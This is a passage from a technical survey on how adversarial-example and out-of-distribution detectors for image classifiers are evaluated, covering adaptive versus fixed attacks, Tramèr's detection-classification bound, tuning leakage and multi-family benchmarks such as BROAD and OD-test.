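Noise images and photographs of unknown classes do not depend on the detector, so a detector that catches 90% of a large sample of either should catch about 90% of further images from the same source. But an attacker can choose inputs after the detector is in place and discard any that it flags. Earlier samples do not represent these inputs, because the attacker selects them to get past the detector.

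Zhao and colleagues used fixed attacks, which are computed against the classifier without regard to the detector. Their AUROCs measure how well a detector catches those attacks. An attacker who responds to the detector can evade it at least as well as a fixed attack does, and usually much better.

### Why a fixed attack gives only an upper bound

For an attacked image $x'$, let $A(x')$ be the share of normal inputs with a lower anomaly score. The AUROC on a set of attacked images is the average of $A(x')$ over the set. Let $T(x)$ contain every altered version of image $x$ that the attacker could use. A fixed attack $g$ picks one of them, $g(x)$, while a perfect attacker picks the one with the lowest score. Therefore

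$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{worst}} = \text{mean}_x \min_{x' \in T(x)} A(x') \;\le\; \text{mean}_x\, A(g(x)) = \text{AUROC}_g$$

Testing a detector on several fixed attacks can still overstate its performance against an attacker who responds to it. Suppose the first attack gives $A$ values of 0.9 and 0.3 on two images, and the second gives 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging each pair gives AUROCs of 0.6 and 0.5. An attacker who picks the attack with the lower $A$ for each image gets 0.2 and 0.3, an AUROC of 0.25.

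Detectors often perform much worse against attackers who respond to them than against fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that ten published detectors failed once attackers took them into account.

The inequality also applies to attacks aimed at the detector. If such an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, so even a careful test gives only an upper bound on the detector's robustness. A guarantee requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change to the input can evade the detector.

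### One detector, two attackers

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested the same detector against both fixed attacks and attackers who respond to it. TriScore combines the energy score with measures of how close an image lies to a class boundary and how much the network's answer changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Across ten fixed attacks, it had the highest mean AUROC of 16 detectors on each of four ImageNet networks, though often by only a point or two.

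They then attacked 2,000 images per network, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, and measured the share of images that the network misclassified and the detector missed at a 5% false alarm rate. The last two columns give this share for an attacker who ignores the detector and for one who knows it fully.

| Network | Mean AUROC, ten fixed attacks | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker knows the detector |
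|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 72.0% | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| Vision transformer | 63.1% | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T, another transformer, appeared safest against the fixed attack but was the worst against the attacker who responded to the detector. The fixed attack therefore poorly predicted even how the networks would rank. Gursoy and Mansard claim robustness only against attackers who ignore the detector.

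### What an evaluation has to declare

An attack result means little without a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates the attacker's knowledge of the classifier from their knowledge of the detector. An attacker may know nothing about the detector, know its type but not its details, or know everything about it. "White-box" usually refers to knowledge of the classifier alone, so a white-box attacker may still know nothing about the detector.

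The attacker's aim matters too. In Gursoy and Mansard's test, the attacker wants a wrong answer that raises no alarm. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) describe two attacks on the anomaly score itself. One makes an OOD input look normal, and the other makes a normal input look anomalous, which could flood a system with false alarms. They report that ODIN and PRO, a detector that perturbs each input to lower the network's confidence, each resist only one of these attacks. Their own detector scores many noisy copies of an input and uses both the median score and its stability. They claim it beats earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points under attack. Defences that use randomness can be hard to evaluate, so this result needs testing with independent attacks before anyone relies on it.

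*HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that training a classifier against attacks on normal inputs is not enough for robust OOD detection. In the example, the model must also be trained on attacked outliers.

An evaluation also needs to specify how much an attacker may change the input. One detector of attacks on handwritten digits was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. If changes that large are allowed, an attacker can often replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could reliably tell from a normal 8.

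An evaluation must state whether failed attacks count as anomalies, because shift detection and error detection treat them differently. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, the PGD attack succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images and the single-step FGSM attack on 59%. If the failed FGSM images stay in the test set as anomalies and score like normal images, a detector that catches every successful attack has an AUROC of only about 0.80.

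### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time is unlimited, detectors can withstand attacks at most twice as large as classifiers can. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to refuse an answer, while a classifier has to label the attacked image correctly.

In the proof, a "detector" is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects, which works as follows on an input $\hat x$:

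1. Run the detector on $\hat x$, and return its class if it does not reject.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the class of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

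$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so it can accept $x'$ only with the correct class. The new classifier is therefore right on every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

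Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier assigns a different class to some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Both constructions require searching every nearby image, which is intractable for a deep network, but neither needs extra training data.

### Checking strong claims

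The theorem lets a reader compare a detector's claims with those for robust classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. Many papers on detectors do not report robust accuracy directly, but a false alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold give a lower bound on what they claim:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{false alarm rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{classifier's ordinary error}$$

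One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported miss rate of at most 19% at a false alarm rate of at most 20%, on a classifier with 5% ordinary error. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. If they are correct, then by the theorem a classifier with the same robust accuracy must exist for attacks half as large, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One of these 12 was Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, whose results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier that is at least 81% accurate when every pixel can change by up to 10/255, compared with 59% for the best existing one. Most of the 14 papers reported tests against only fixed attacks but presented the results as if they covered all attacks.

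The same calculation applies to the Swin-T results. The attacker who ignored the detector succeeded on 16.3% of images, false alarms add 5%, and the network misclassified about 19% of the unaltered images. If this attack were the strongest possible, robust accuracy would be at least 60% at 4/255, which implies a classifier with 60% accuracy at 2/255. Tramèr's comparison lists 55% for an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attacks, against changes only half that size. Such robustness would be surprising in a network that only had a detector added, and the second attack confirmed that the network lacked it.

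The theorem does not disprove strong claims about detectors. A detector's designers may have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, though they should then be able to defend that claim too. More computing time per input might also allow much more robust classifiers. Tramèr considers this unlikely because existing evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of data.

The theorem cannot be used to check most of the attack results in OOD benchmarks, because they report only AUROC, which gives no useful bound on robust accuracy by itself. It does not cover adversarial patches measured in the usual way, by their size in adjacent pixels, because the proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and this measure does not. It also does not limit the detection of noise or unknown classes, where nobody is searching for a nearby image that passes the detector.

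### The worst of several attacks

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* tested 16 detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It used four attacks, namely FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a masked version of PGD that can change one patch of the image by any amount and so leaves a visible mark. The table gives AUROCs in percent for five detectors on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, where each of the four attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time. The last two columns are derived from the others.

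| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 89.98 | 52.93 | 49.18 | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23 | 50.99 | 73.33 | 65.11 | 71.2 | 51.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.74 | 48.40 | 68.43 | 58.09 | 57.7 | 48.4 |
| Maximum softmax | 4.08 | 22.21 | 70.45 | 60.76 | 39.4 | 4.1 |
| Energy | 0.12 | 10.64 | 74.42 | 63.79 | 37.2 | 0.1 |

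Mahalanobis has the best mean of these detectors and looks moderately useful on that measure, but its lowest value is no better than chance. None of the 16 detectors has a lowest value above 51%. An attacker who knew only this table would use DeepFool against Mahalanobis and PGD against energy.

These attacks all target the classifier, so the lowest column, which gives the worst result across four fixed attacks, is only an upper bound on performance against an attacker who adapts to the detector. The paper acknowledges this limit and proposes progressively harder tests, from strong attacks on large networks to attacks adapted to the detector. It advises against FGSM, which is weak because it takes only one step.

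### Searching for the worst outlier

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, come closer to testing the worst case. They start with OOD images and search for natural-looking variations that the detector scores as most normal. The search needs only the detector's score. It can rotate, shift, scale or shear an image, change its colours, or search the outputs of a generator trained on the OOD set. For comparison, they also search for pixel changes of up to 0.01 of the pixel range.

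The normal images came from CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs in percent for four of the detectors on SVHN images of house numbers, first unchanged and then after each search. ATOM is a classifier trained with attacked outliers.

| Detector | Unchanged | Pixel changes | Geometry | Colour | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
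| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

The four detectors score within half a point of each other on the ordinary test, but their scores on generated images differ by up to 72 points. ATOM withstands the pixel changes almost perfectly, but not the generated images. CSI shows the opposite pattern, and its good results on geometry and colour may come from training on similar transformations. Each "worst case" is therefore the worst only among the changes chosen for that test.

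These AUROCs still average over many searches. Yoon and colleagues also report how each detector's most normal-looking outlier ranked among 10,000 normal test images. The ideal rank is 10,000, where the outlier scores as more anomalous than every normal image. At 5% false alarms, an outlier needs a rank of about 9,500 to be caught. Every detector would have missed its most normal-looking generated house number, which ranked 6,866 for CSI, the best detector by this measure, and 2 for Mahalanobis.

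The search might miss worse outliers than the ones it finds, particularly for the pixel changes. Yoon and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the detector's internals would be stronger there.

### The case for testing fixed attacks

A fixed attack is a realistic threat if the attacker does not know about the detector. Attackers can also compute images on one network and use them against another, and BROAD's black-box tests showed that this can work. An attacker who reuses these images has not adapted them to any detector, and a detector that catches them prevents real harm.

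Fixed attacks also take little compute and are easy to repeat, and a bad result is conclusive. If the energy detector has an AUROC of 0.12% on PGD, that is enough to show that it cannot be trusted against deliberate attacks, without testing a better attacker.

The argument is weaker for good results, because the attacker may not need to know the exact detector. Gursoy and Mansard tested five other detectors, including energy and maximum softmax, on the images they had optimised against TriScore. At least 99% of the images evaded those detectors too. Yoon and colleagues found that failures carried over most readily between detectors of similar design, while outlier exposure and CSI caught each other's worst cases. Keeping a detector secret therefore offers little protection if it resembles a well-known one. None of these studies measured how many real attackers are uninformed, so users have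 to judge that from the application.

### Should a worst-case figure enter the average?

A weighted average of the worst-case and ordinary AUROCs would correctly describe a mixture of adversarial and ordinary anomalies under narrow conditions: the attacker's share of the anomalies is known, the attacker has exactly the tested powers, and the normal inputs stay the same.

An average score assumes a fixed mix of inputs, but in practice the attacker controls the mix. Averaged over unchanged images, pixel changes and generated images, ATOM scores 86.8% and CSI 84.0%. But an attacker able to use either pixel changes or generated images would use generated images against ATOM, which then scores 61.6%, and pixel changes against CSI, which then scores 63.0%. The two detectors would therefore face different mixes of inputs. The number of attacks can also depend on the detector, because a weak one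 attracts more of them.

The figures also differ in reliability. An AUROC on noise estimates how well a detector will perform on more noise of the same kind. The lowest AUROC found by searching for attacks is only an upper bound on the detector's worst-case AUROC, and a less thorough search can leave a larger gap between the two. Averaging the noise and attack figures therefore gives a detector a higher score if it was tested against a weak attack.

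Results without an attack and under the worst-case attack belong in separate columns, with the attacker's knowledge, aim and permitted change stated beside the worst case. *RODEO* (2025) reports its results this way. On one CIFAR-10 task, its detector had an AUROC of 93.1% without an attack and 0.0% under PGD. A version trained against attacks had 87.4% and 70.2%. Averaging the first version's scores gives about 47%, which is close to guessing and obscures how well it works without an attack and how completely it fails under one.

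## What the detector was shown before the test

The RODEO detector that withstood PGD was trained on attacked images, as its paper openly reports. Many other detectors are also given information about anomalies before a test, often in less visible ways. A designer may use anomalies to train part of the detector, tune a parameter, choose or weight layers, or set the threshold. Each of these uses tends to improve results on similar anomalies, while results on other kinds of anomalies may improve, stay the same or get much worse.

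### Tuning ODIN's parameters

ODIN has two parameters, the temperature and the perturbation size. For each OOD test set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures with 21 perturbation sizes. They kept the combination that missed the fewest held-out anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate, then tested it on the remaining images. The tuning and test images didn't overlap, but the main results show how ODIN performs when the user already has 1,000 examples of the anomalies it will face.

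ODIN was also tuned on one set and tested on others. The table gives the percentage of anomalies missed with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test set | Maximum softmax | ODIN tuned on the same set | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunken | 40.7 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
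| LSUN, shrunken | 33.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

Tuning on cropped LSUN roughly doubled ODIN's miss rate on all three shrunken sets, although ODIN still missed far fewer anomalies than maximum softmax. The choice of tuning images therefore matters more than Liang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it appears to be unimportant, but ODIN keeps most of its advantage even with a poor choice.

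Tuning on noise worked well because it gave the same perturbation size as tuning on any photographic set except cropped LSUN, for which the best size was zero. This agreement may not hold for other normal data. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning gave a temperature of 1,000 on every photographic set but 1 on both noise sets. The cross-tuning results cover only CIFAR-10, so they are weak evidence that noise can replace photographs for tuning.

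### Choosing and weighting layers

Lee and colleagues fit the layer weights of the full Mahalanobis detector by logistic regression, choosing the weighted sum of layer scores that best separates normal inputs from anomalies in a validation set. They see an advantage in this because ineffective layers get weights near zero. However, a layer that doesn't help detect the anomalies in the validation set may be the only useful one for a different family of anomalies.

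A simplified case shows the cost. Suppose an early and a late layer each give a score, and both scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Anomalies of some family raise the average scores by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. With Gaussian scores and weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_1\delta_1 + \alpha_2\delta_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2}}\right)$$

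where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let OOD images raise only the early score, by 3, and attacks raise only the late score, by 3.

| Weights | Early, late | AUROC on OOD images | AUROC on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on OOD images | 1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Fitted on attacks | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Fitting the weights on OOD images improves detection of those images by five points but worsens detection of attacks by 43. If attacks also lowered the early score by 1, the detector fitted on OOD images would have an AUROC of 0.24 on attacks, well below chance. Using a set of anomalies to choose a single layer has the same effect, because it gives that layer all the weight.

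Lee and colleagues criticise ODIN for requiring OOD images that a designer often cannot get. They report that their detector keeps its performance when tuned on training images alone, and that a version tuned on FGSM attacks also detects BIM, DeepFool and CW.

### Training on one attack

LID and the density-and-uncertainty detector both need training on attacked images. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues trained both on FGSM for their main comparison, then repeated part of it with each detector trained on the attack it would be tested on. The table shows detection rates in percent at a 5% false alarm rate for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

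| Attack tested | Density and uncertainty, trained on FGSM | Density and uncertainty, trained on the tested attack | LID, trained on FGSM | LID, trained on the tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM-a | 40.6 | 86.4 | 7.8 | 82.8 |
| BIM-b | 11.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 45.4 |
| JSMA | 77.2 | 97.2 | 37.1 | 94.8 |
| CW | 49.9 | 87.0 | 6.9 | 95.9 |

LID looks either excellent or useless against CW attacks, depending on how it was trained. The 95.9% figure may be inaccurate, because it requires an AUROC of at least 91% and the paper reports 88.75%, but this discrepancy is far too small to explain the difference between the excellent and useless results.

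Training on the attack does not always help. A detector using density and uncertainty scores detected almost no BIM-b images even after training on them, with an AUROC of 49%. The two scores apparently contain little information about that attack on this network.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which helped maximum softmax detect random noise, fine-tunes a network to give low confidence on unrelated images. For their colour-image networks, Zhao and colleagues used 50,000 TinyImageNet photographs as the unrelated images. TinyImageNet was also one of their OOD test sets. No image appeared in both sets, but the network had already been trained to give low confidence on photographs from that collection.

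The benefit extended to images of house numbers, which look quite different from those in TinyImageNet. For maximum softmax on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, the detection rate rose from 36% to 56% on TinyImageNet and from 28% to 61% on house numbers.

On the VGG-16 trained on house numbers, fine-tuning raised the Mahalanobis detection rate on TinyImageNet from 76% to 95% but lowered it on the CW attack from 100% to 23%. Zhao and colleagues' own method improved on CW, from 67% to 92%. A test on OOD inputs alone would not have shown either change on CW. Fine-tuning changes the network as well as the detector, so part of these changes may come from the attack working differently on the new network.

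### Setting the threshold

A threshold tuned on one kind of anomaly can miss another kind, even when every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. Suppose normal inputs score up to 0.3, inputs from unknown classes score between 0.35 and 0.5, and noise scores above 0.8. A designer who tunes on noise might set the threshold at 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. The detector would then catch all the noise but miss every input from an unknown class, although its AUROC is 1 on both.

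Setting the threshold on normal inputs avoids this problem. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, but they used the normal test images, which fixes the false alarm rate at exactly 5% on those images. A user would have to estimate the thresholds from other normal images. With 1,000 images per class, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, the false alarm rate for a class would usually be between about 3.5% and 6.5%. This leak is small compared with the others.

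### The uniform framework of 2021

The 2021 method fits two boundaries to normal images, one at an early layer and one at the logits. Fitting them requires no known OOD set or attack algorithm, which is the claim made in the paper's summary for the whole method. But Zhao and colleagues chose the early layer by its errors on an OOD set. They also compared weights for the two layers on OOD, adversarial and noise sets, using the CIFAR-10 ResNet, before settling on equal weights.

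The weighting probably inflated the results very little, because most designers would choose equal weights without seeing any anomalies, and the same weighting was used for all five networks. The choice of layer matters more, because a network can have dozens of layers and the selection favours whichever one separates OOD images best. Still, the results for all three families come from a single detector with one set of choices.

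### The critical-paths detector of 2025

The same group's 2025 method selects its features by searching for them, and the search needs anomalies. A path contains one neuron from each layer of the network, or one channel averaged over the image where the layer is convolutional. The number of possible paths is the product of the layer sizes, far too many to try them all. For each class, Zhao and colleagues search as follows:

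1. Pick a random path and fit a boundary around the values that the class's training images produce on it.
2. Score a mixed set of normal test images and anomalies with this boundary, and record the share of anomalies flagged at 5% false alarms.
3. Replace the neuron in one random layer, fit a new boundary and score the mixed set again.
4. Keep whichever path flags more anomalies, and repeat for 5,000 replacements.
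5. Repeat the whole search from new starting points until there are 21 paths.

At test time, the network first assigns the input to a class. The 21 boundaries for that class then vote on whether the input is normal. If they disagree, the final score is the median score on the majority side. If they all agree, it is the most extreme score in that direction.

The anomalies in the mixed set depend on the task. For OOD and noise tests, they are Fashion-MNIST clothing images for the digit network and TinyImageNet photographs for the other networks. For attack tests, they are images from all five tested attacks or, in a second version, from FGSM alone. The detector therefore uses different paths in the attack tables than in the OOD and noise tables.

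On OOD images, the method had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in all 18 tests. On attacks, the version selected on all five attacks had the best AUROC in 11 of 25 tests. It also detected all the random noise and at least 98.8% of fooling images on every network. Noise is the only family absent from every mixed set, so the noise result does test the method on an unseen family, but the test was easy because the early-layer detector did just as well.

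Zhao and colleagues also tested 21 paths drawn from neurons that an existing method, Neuron Path Coverage, had selected using only training images, with the same kind of boundary and the same voting. Comparing the results with those from their own paths isolates much of the anomalies' contribution. The table gives detection rates in percent, averaged over the five networks, and each heading names the anomalies used before the test.

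| Attack tested | LID: FGSM | LID: all five | Paths: none | Paths: FGSM | Paths: all five | Mahalanobis: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.1 | 58.4 | 89.8 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 64.9 |
| PGD | 25.8 | 47.1 | 69.3 | 82.5 | 89.4 | 42.6 |
| JSMA | 36.9 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| CW | 19.5 | 64.6 | 59.0 | 55.5 | 84.4 | 68.2 |
| DeepFool | 21.1 | 60.1 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 80.5 | 61.3 |

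Selecting paths on FGSM helped against FGSM and PGD, which both follow the gradient of the network's error. It did not help against JSMA, CW or DeepFool, where paths selected without any anomalies did slightly better. On the four attacks other than FGSM, the path detector outperformed Mahalanobis by an average of 23 points when its designer had examples of all the attacks, but by only three when its designer had examples of FGSM alone.

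The detectors also had unequal access to anomalies. Zhao and colleagues again used the single-layer Mahalanobis detector to avoid tuning on anomalies, but their own search requires them. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the single-layer version caught 9.7% of CW images, compared with 85.0% for the path detector. Lee and colleagues report 95.8% for their full version on a different CIFAR-10 ResNet. The attack settings may differ, so this figure does not show that the full Mahalanobis detector would have won, but access to anomalies could well have decided the result.

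Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing generality in one experiment, where they exchanged the selection sets on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Using paths selected on attacks to detect OOD images and noise made little difference. Using paths selected on OOD images to detect attacks usually lowered the AUROC slightly, with large losses in a few cases. The detection rate can fall much more than the AUROC. For CW on VGG-16, changing the selection set from all attacks to FGSM alone lowered the AUROC by 2.3 points and the detection rate by 11.6 points.

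The paper's claim of generality therefore applies mainly to the search procedure, which can produce a good detector for each family of anomalies when it has suitable examples to search with. A user who does not know which family to expect has to choose one set of paths, and only the exchange experiment gives evidence of how that choice affects detection.

### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed OD-test, which takes the anomalies for tuning and the anomalies for testing from different datasets. Each trial uses three datasets. The first supplies normal inputs, the second anomalies for tuning, and the third anomalies for the test. The designer may fit anything on the first two, including the threshold. The test then measures accuracy on equal numbers of unused normal inputs and anomalies from the third dataset, so random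 guessing scores 50%. OD-test averages the accuracies over all compatible combinations of datasets.

The normal data came from six image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The anomalies came from the other collections, typeface letters, and uniform and Gaussian noise, with overlapping classes removed. The study ran each method on 308 combinations and included about 10,000 experiments in total.

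A plain classifier trained to separate the first dataset from the second was almost perfectly accurate on those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the anomalies came from the third dataset. ODIN was the best method on larger images, though its average accuracy on them was below 80%. Nearest-neighbour detectors that compared raw pixels were competitive on small grey images but performed close to chance on larger, more varied ones.

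These accuracies are from 2018 and are weak evidence about current detectors. They are also not comparable with AUROCs, because a method that ranks inputs well still loses accuracy if the anomalies used to tune it lead to a poor threshold. Counting that loss is fair for a designer who also sets thresholds using anomalies, but not for one who sets them on normal inputs.

OD-test requires the tuning and test outliers to come from different datasets, but those datasets can be of the same kind. For example, CIFAR-100 can be used for tuning and TinyImageNet for testing, although both contain small photographs of everyday objects. Shafaei and colleagues recognise that a detector can score well by overfitting when the two sets are similar, so they average over many combinations of datasets, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also leave out adversarial inputs.

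### Holding out a whole family

The same idea works with families in place of datasets. With families such as OOD, noise and adversarial inputs, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the network, and divide the normal inputs into training, tuning and test sets. Divide each anomaly family into a tuning set and a test set.
2. Choose one family to hold out. Remove it from every decision about the detector, including training, auxiliary images, parameters, layers, weights and the choice between versions.
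3. Tune the detector on the remaining families by a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest mean detection rate.
4. Set the threshold on normal tuning inputs alone, at 5% false alarms.
5. Freeze the detector and test it on every family, including the one held out.
6. Repeat until each family has been held out once. Then tune once with all families and once with none, and give every competing detector the same treatment.

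For $K$ families this takes $K+2$ rounds of tuning. The useful quantity for family $k$ is the difference between two detection rates:

$$\text{gain from seeing } k = D_k(\text{tuned on all families}) - D_k(\text{tuned without } k)$$

A large gain means the published result depends on prior knowledge of the family. In a small-scale example with single attacks, the path detector's detection rate for CW was 84.4% when its search included all attacks and 55.5% when it included only FGSM, a gain of 28.9 points. A strict version of this comparison would leave only CW out of the search, while holding out the whole family would remove every attack.

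Fooling images are borderline inputs that resemble attacks, so an evaluator who holds out either the adversarial or the noise family should also exclude them from tuning. Pretraining is harder to control. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have learned from labeled examples of the classes that several OOD test sets treat as "unknown". Even when the data are strictly separated, researchers usually know which families a benchmark contains when they design a detector for it.

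Three or four families of anomalies give only a few held-out results. These results estimate how well a detector handles the particular families held out, and a new family may resemble none of them. BROAD uses default parameters instead of tuning on anomalies, which is simpler but cannot show whether tuning on some families makes the detector worse on others.

### When knowledge of anomalies is legitimate

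Designers usually know something about the anomalies their detector will face. For example, anyone can obtain published attack programs. Refusing to use this knowledge would make the detector worse for no practical benefit. Shafaei and colleagues accept that a practitioner may tune a detector using the expected frequency and risk of anomalies, although they leave both out of their comparison.

The objection is right about anomalies the user can foresee. The relevant result for those is the one with the family included in tuning, and the held-out result applies to the rest. If $s$ is the probability that an anomaly comes from a family the designer had examples of, the expected detection rate is $s$ times the first result plus $1-s$ times the second.

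The CW figures give a rough illustration. The path detector catches 84.4% if its designer had the attack for tuning and 55.5% otherwise, while the single-layer Mahalanobis detector catches 68.2% either way. The path detector is therefore better if $s$ is above 0.44. A user facing only well-known attack programs might reasonably put $s$ higher than that. An attacker who knows which attacks were used for tuning can choose a different one, which brings $s$ close to zero.

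## Benchmarks that test several kinds of anomaly side by side

In BROAD, the five-family benchmark, detectors use default settings instead of learning from anomalies. Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that some prior knowledge remains, because earlier researchers had found ODIN's default parameters by tuning on unknown classes.

BROAD's five families contain 12 datasets, which give 14 test sets for each network because both attacks have a white-box and a black-box version. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report only AUROC and call the other usual measures redundant, so the results don't show how many anomalies a detector would catch at a fixed false alarm rate.

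### Seventeen detectors on five families

The table covers six of the 17 existing detectors that BROAD compares. Three of the six have not been introduced yet. GradNorm measures how much a training step towards equal class probabilities would change the network's weights, and this change tends to be larger for normal images. DICE computes the energy score using only the most important weights of the last layer. SHE compares an image's features with a stored average pattern for the predicted class. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first for the transformer and then for ResNet-50.

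| Detector | Unknown classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several labels | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.6 / 67.3 | 58.5 / 61.2 | 64.8 / 55.6 | 78.6 / 86.7 | 71.9 / 67.5 | 72.9 / 67.7 | 58.5 / 55.6 |
| GradNorm | 90.9 / 75.5 | 65.2 / 56.5 | 72.2 / 65.6 | 85.0 / 89.4 | 69.6 / 54.5 | 76.6 / 68.3 | 65.2 / 54.5 |
| DICE | 55.7 / 74.5 | 78.3 / 58.8 | 77.8 / 59.4 | 86.7 / 91.4 | 61.2 / 60.0 | 72.0 / 68.8 | 55.7 / 58.8 |
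| SHE | 91.0 / 76.7 | 72.2 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 63.9 | 82.4 / 89.8 | 60.9 / 60.9 | 74.7 / 71.9 | 60.9 / 60.9 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 / 72.3 | 74.8 / 68.9 | 69.0 / 55.4 | 83.3 / 75.2 | 63.4 / 38.9 | 77.6 / 62.2 | 63.4 / 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 / 72.7 | 85.6 / 71.5 | 72.5 / 60.9 | 95.6 / 89.4 | 26.1 / 30.0 | 73.8 / 64.9 | 26.1 / 30.0 |

On both networks, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector was the best of the 17 on attacks and the worst on images with several labels. Its result on the multi-label images was 26.1% with the transformer, which means that a photograph of two known objects got a lower anomaly score than an ordinary ImageNet photograph about three times out of four.

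One possible reason, which BROAD did not test, is that mixing two objects brings the features unusually close to average. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1 within a class. A normal image then lies at a squared distance of about 100 from its class mean. If a photograph of two objects has features halfway between those of two ordinary photographs, random variation contributes only about 50 to its squared distance from either class mean. The gap between the two means adds a quarter of the squared gap. If the squared gap is 100, the total is about 75, so the mixed photograph scores as more normal than a typical image of one object. If the squared gap is more than 200, the total rises above 100. A wider gap between classes might explain why the last layer did better on the transformer, but it doesn't explain the 38.9% on ResNet-50.

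On the transformer, the last-layer Mahalanobis detector has the highest mean, at 77.6% against 76.6% for GradNorm, but GradNorm has the highest result on its worst family, at 65.2% against 63.4%. Both differences are small, and the result for the worst family is itself an average. GradNorm's 65.2% on attacks includes 84.4% on one set of AutoAttack images and 35.0% on PGD images computed against the transformer itself. The last-layer Mahalanobis detector never falls below 53.6% on any single test set, so a user worried about the worst test set would prefer it.

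Synthetic images show the same problem with family averages. Maximum softmax on ResNet-50 has an average AUROC of 55.6% for this family, but it scored 69.8% on Stable Diffusion images and 41.4% on BigGAN images. ResNet-50 classified only 47% of the Stable Diffusion images correctly, but it was more accurate on BigGAN images than on real photographs. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet and may produce unusually typical examples of each class, which a confidence-based detector would rate as more normal than real ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues write that many detectors beat chance on synthetic images regardless of the generator. On ResNet-50, however, 12 of the 17 detectors scored below chance on BigGAN images.

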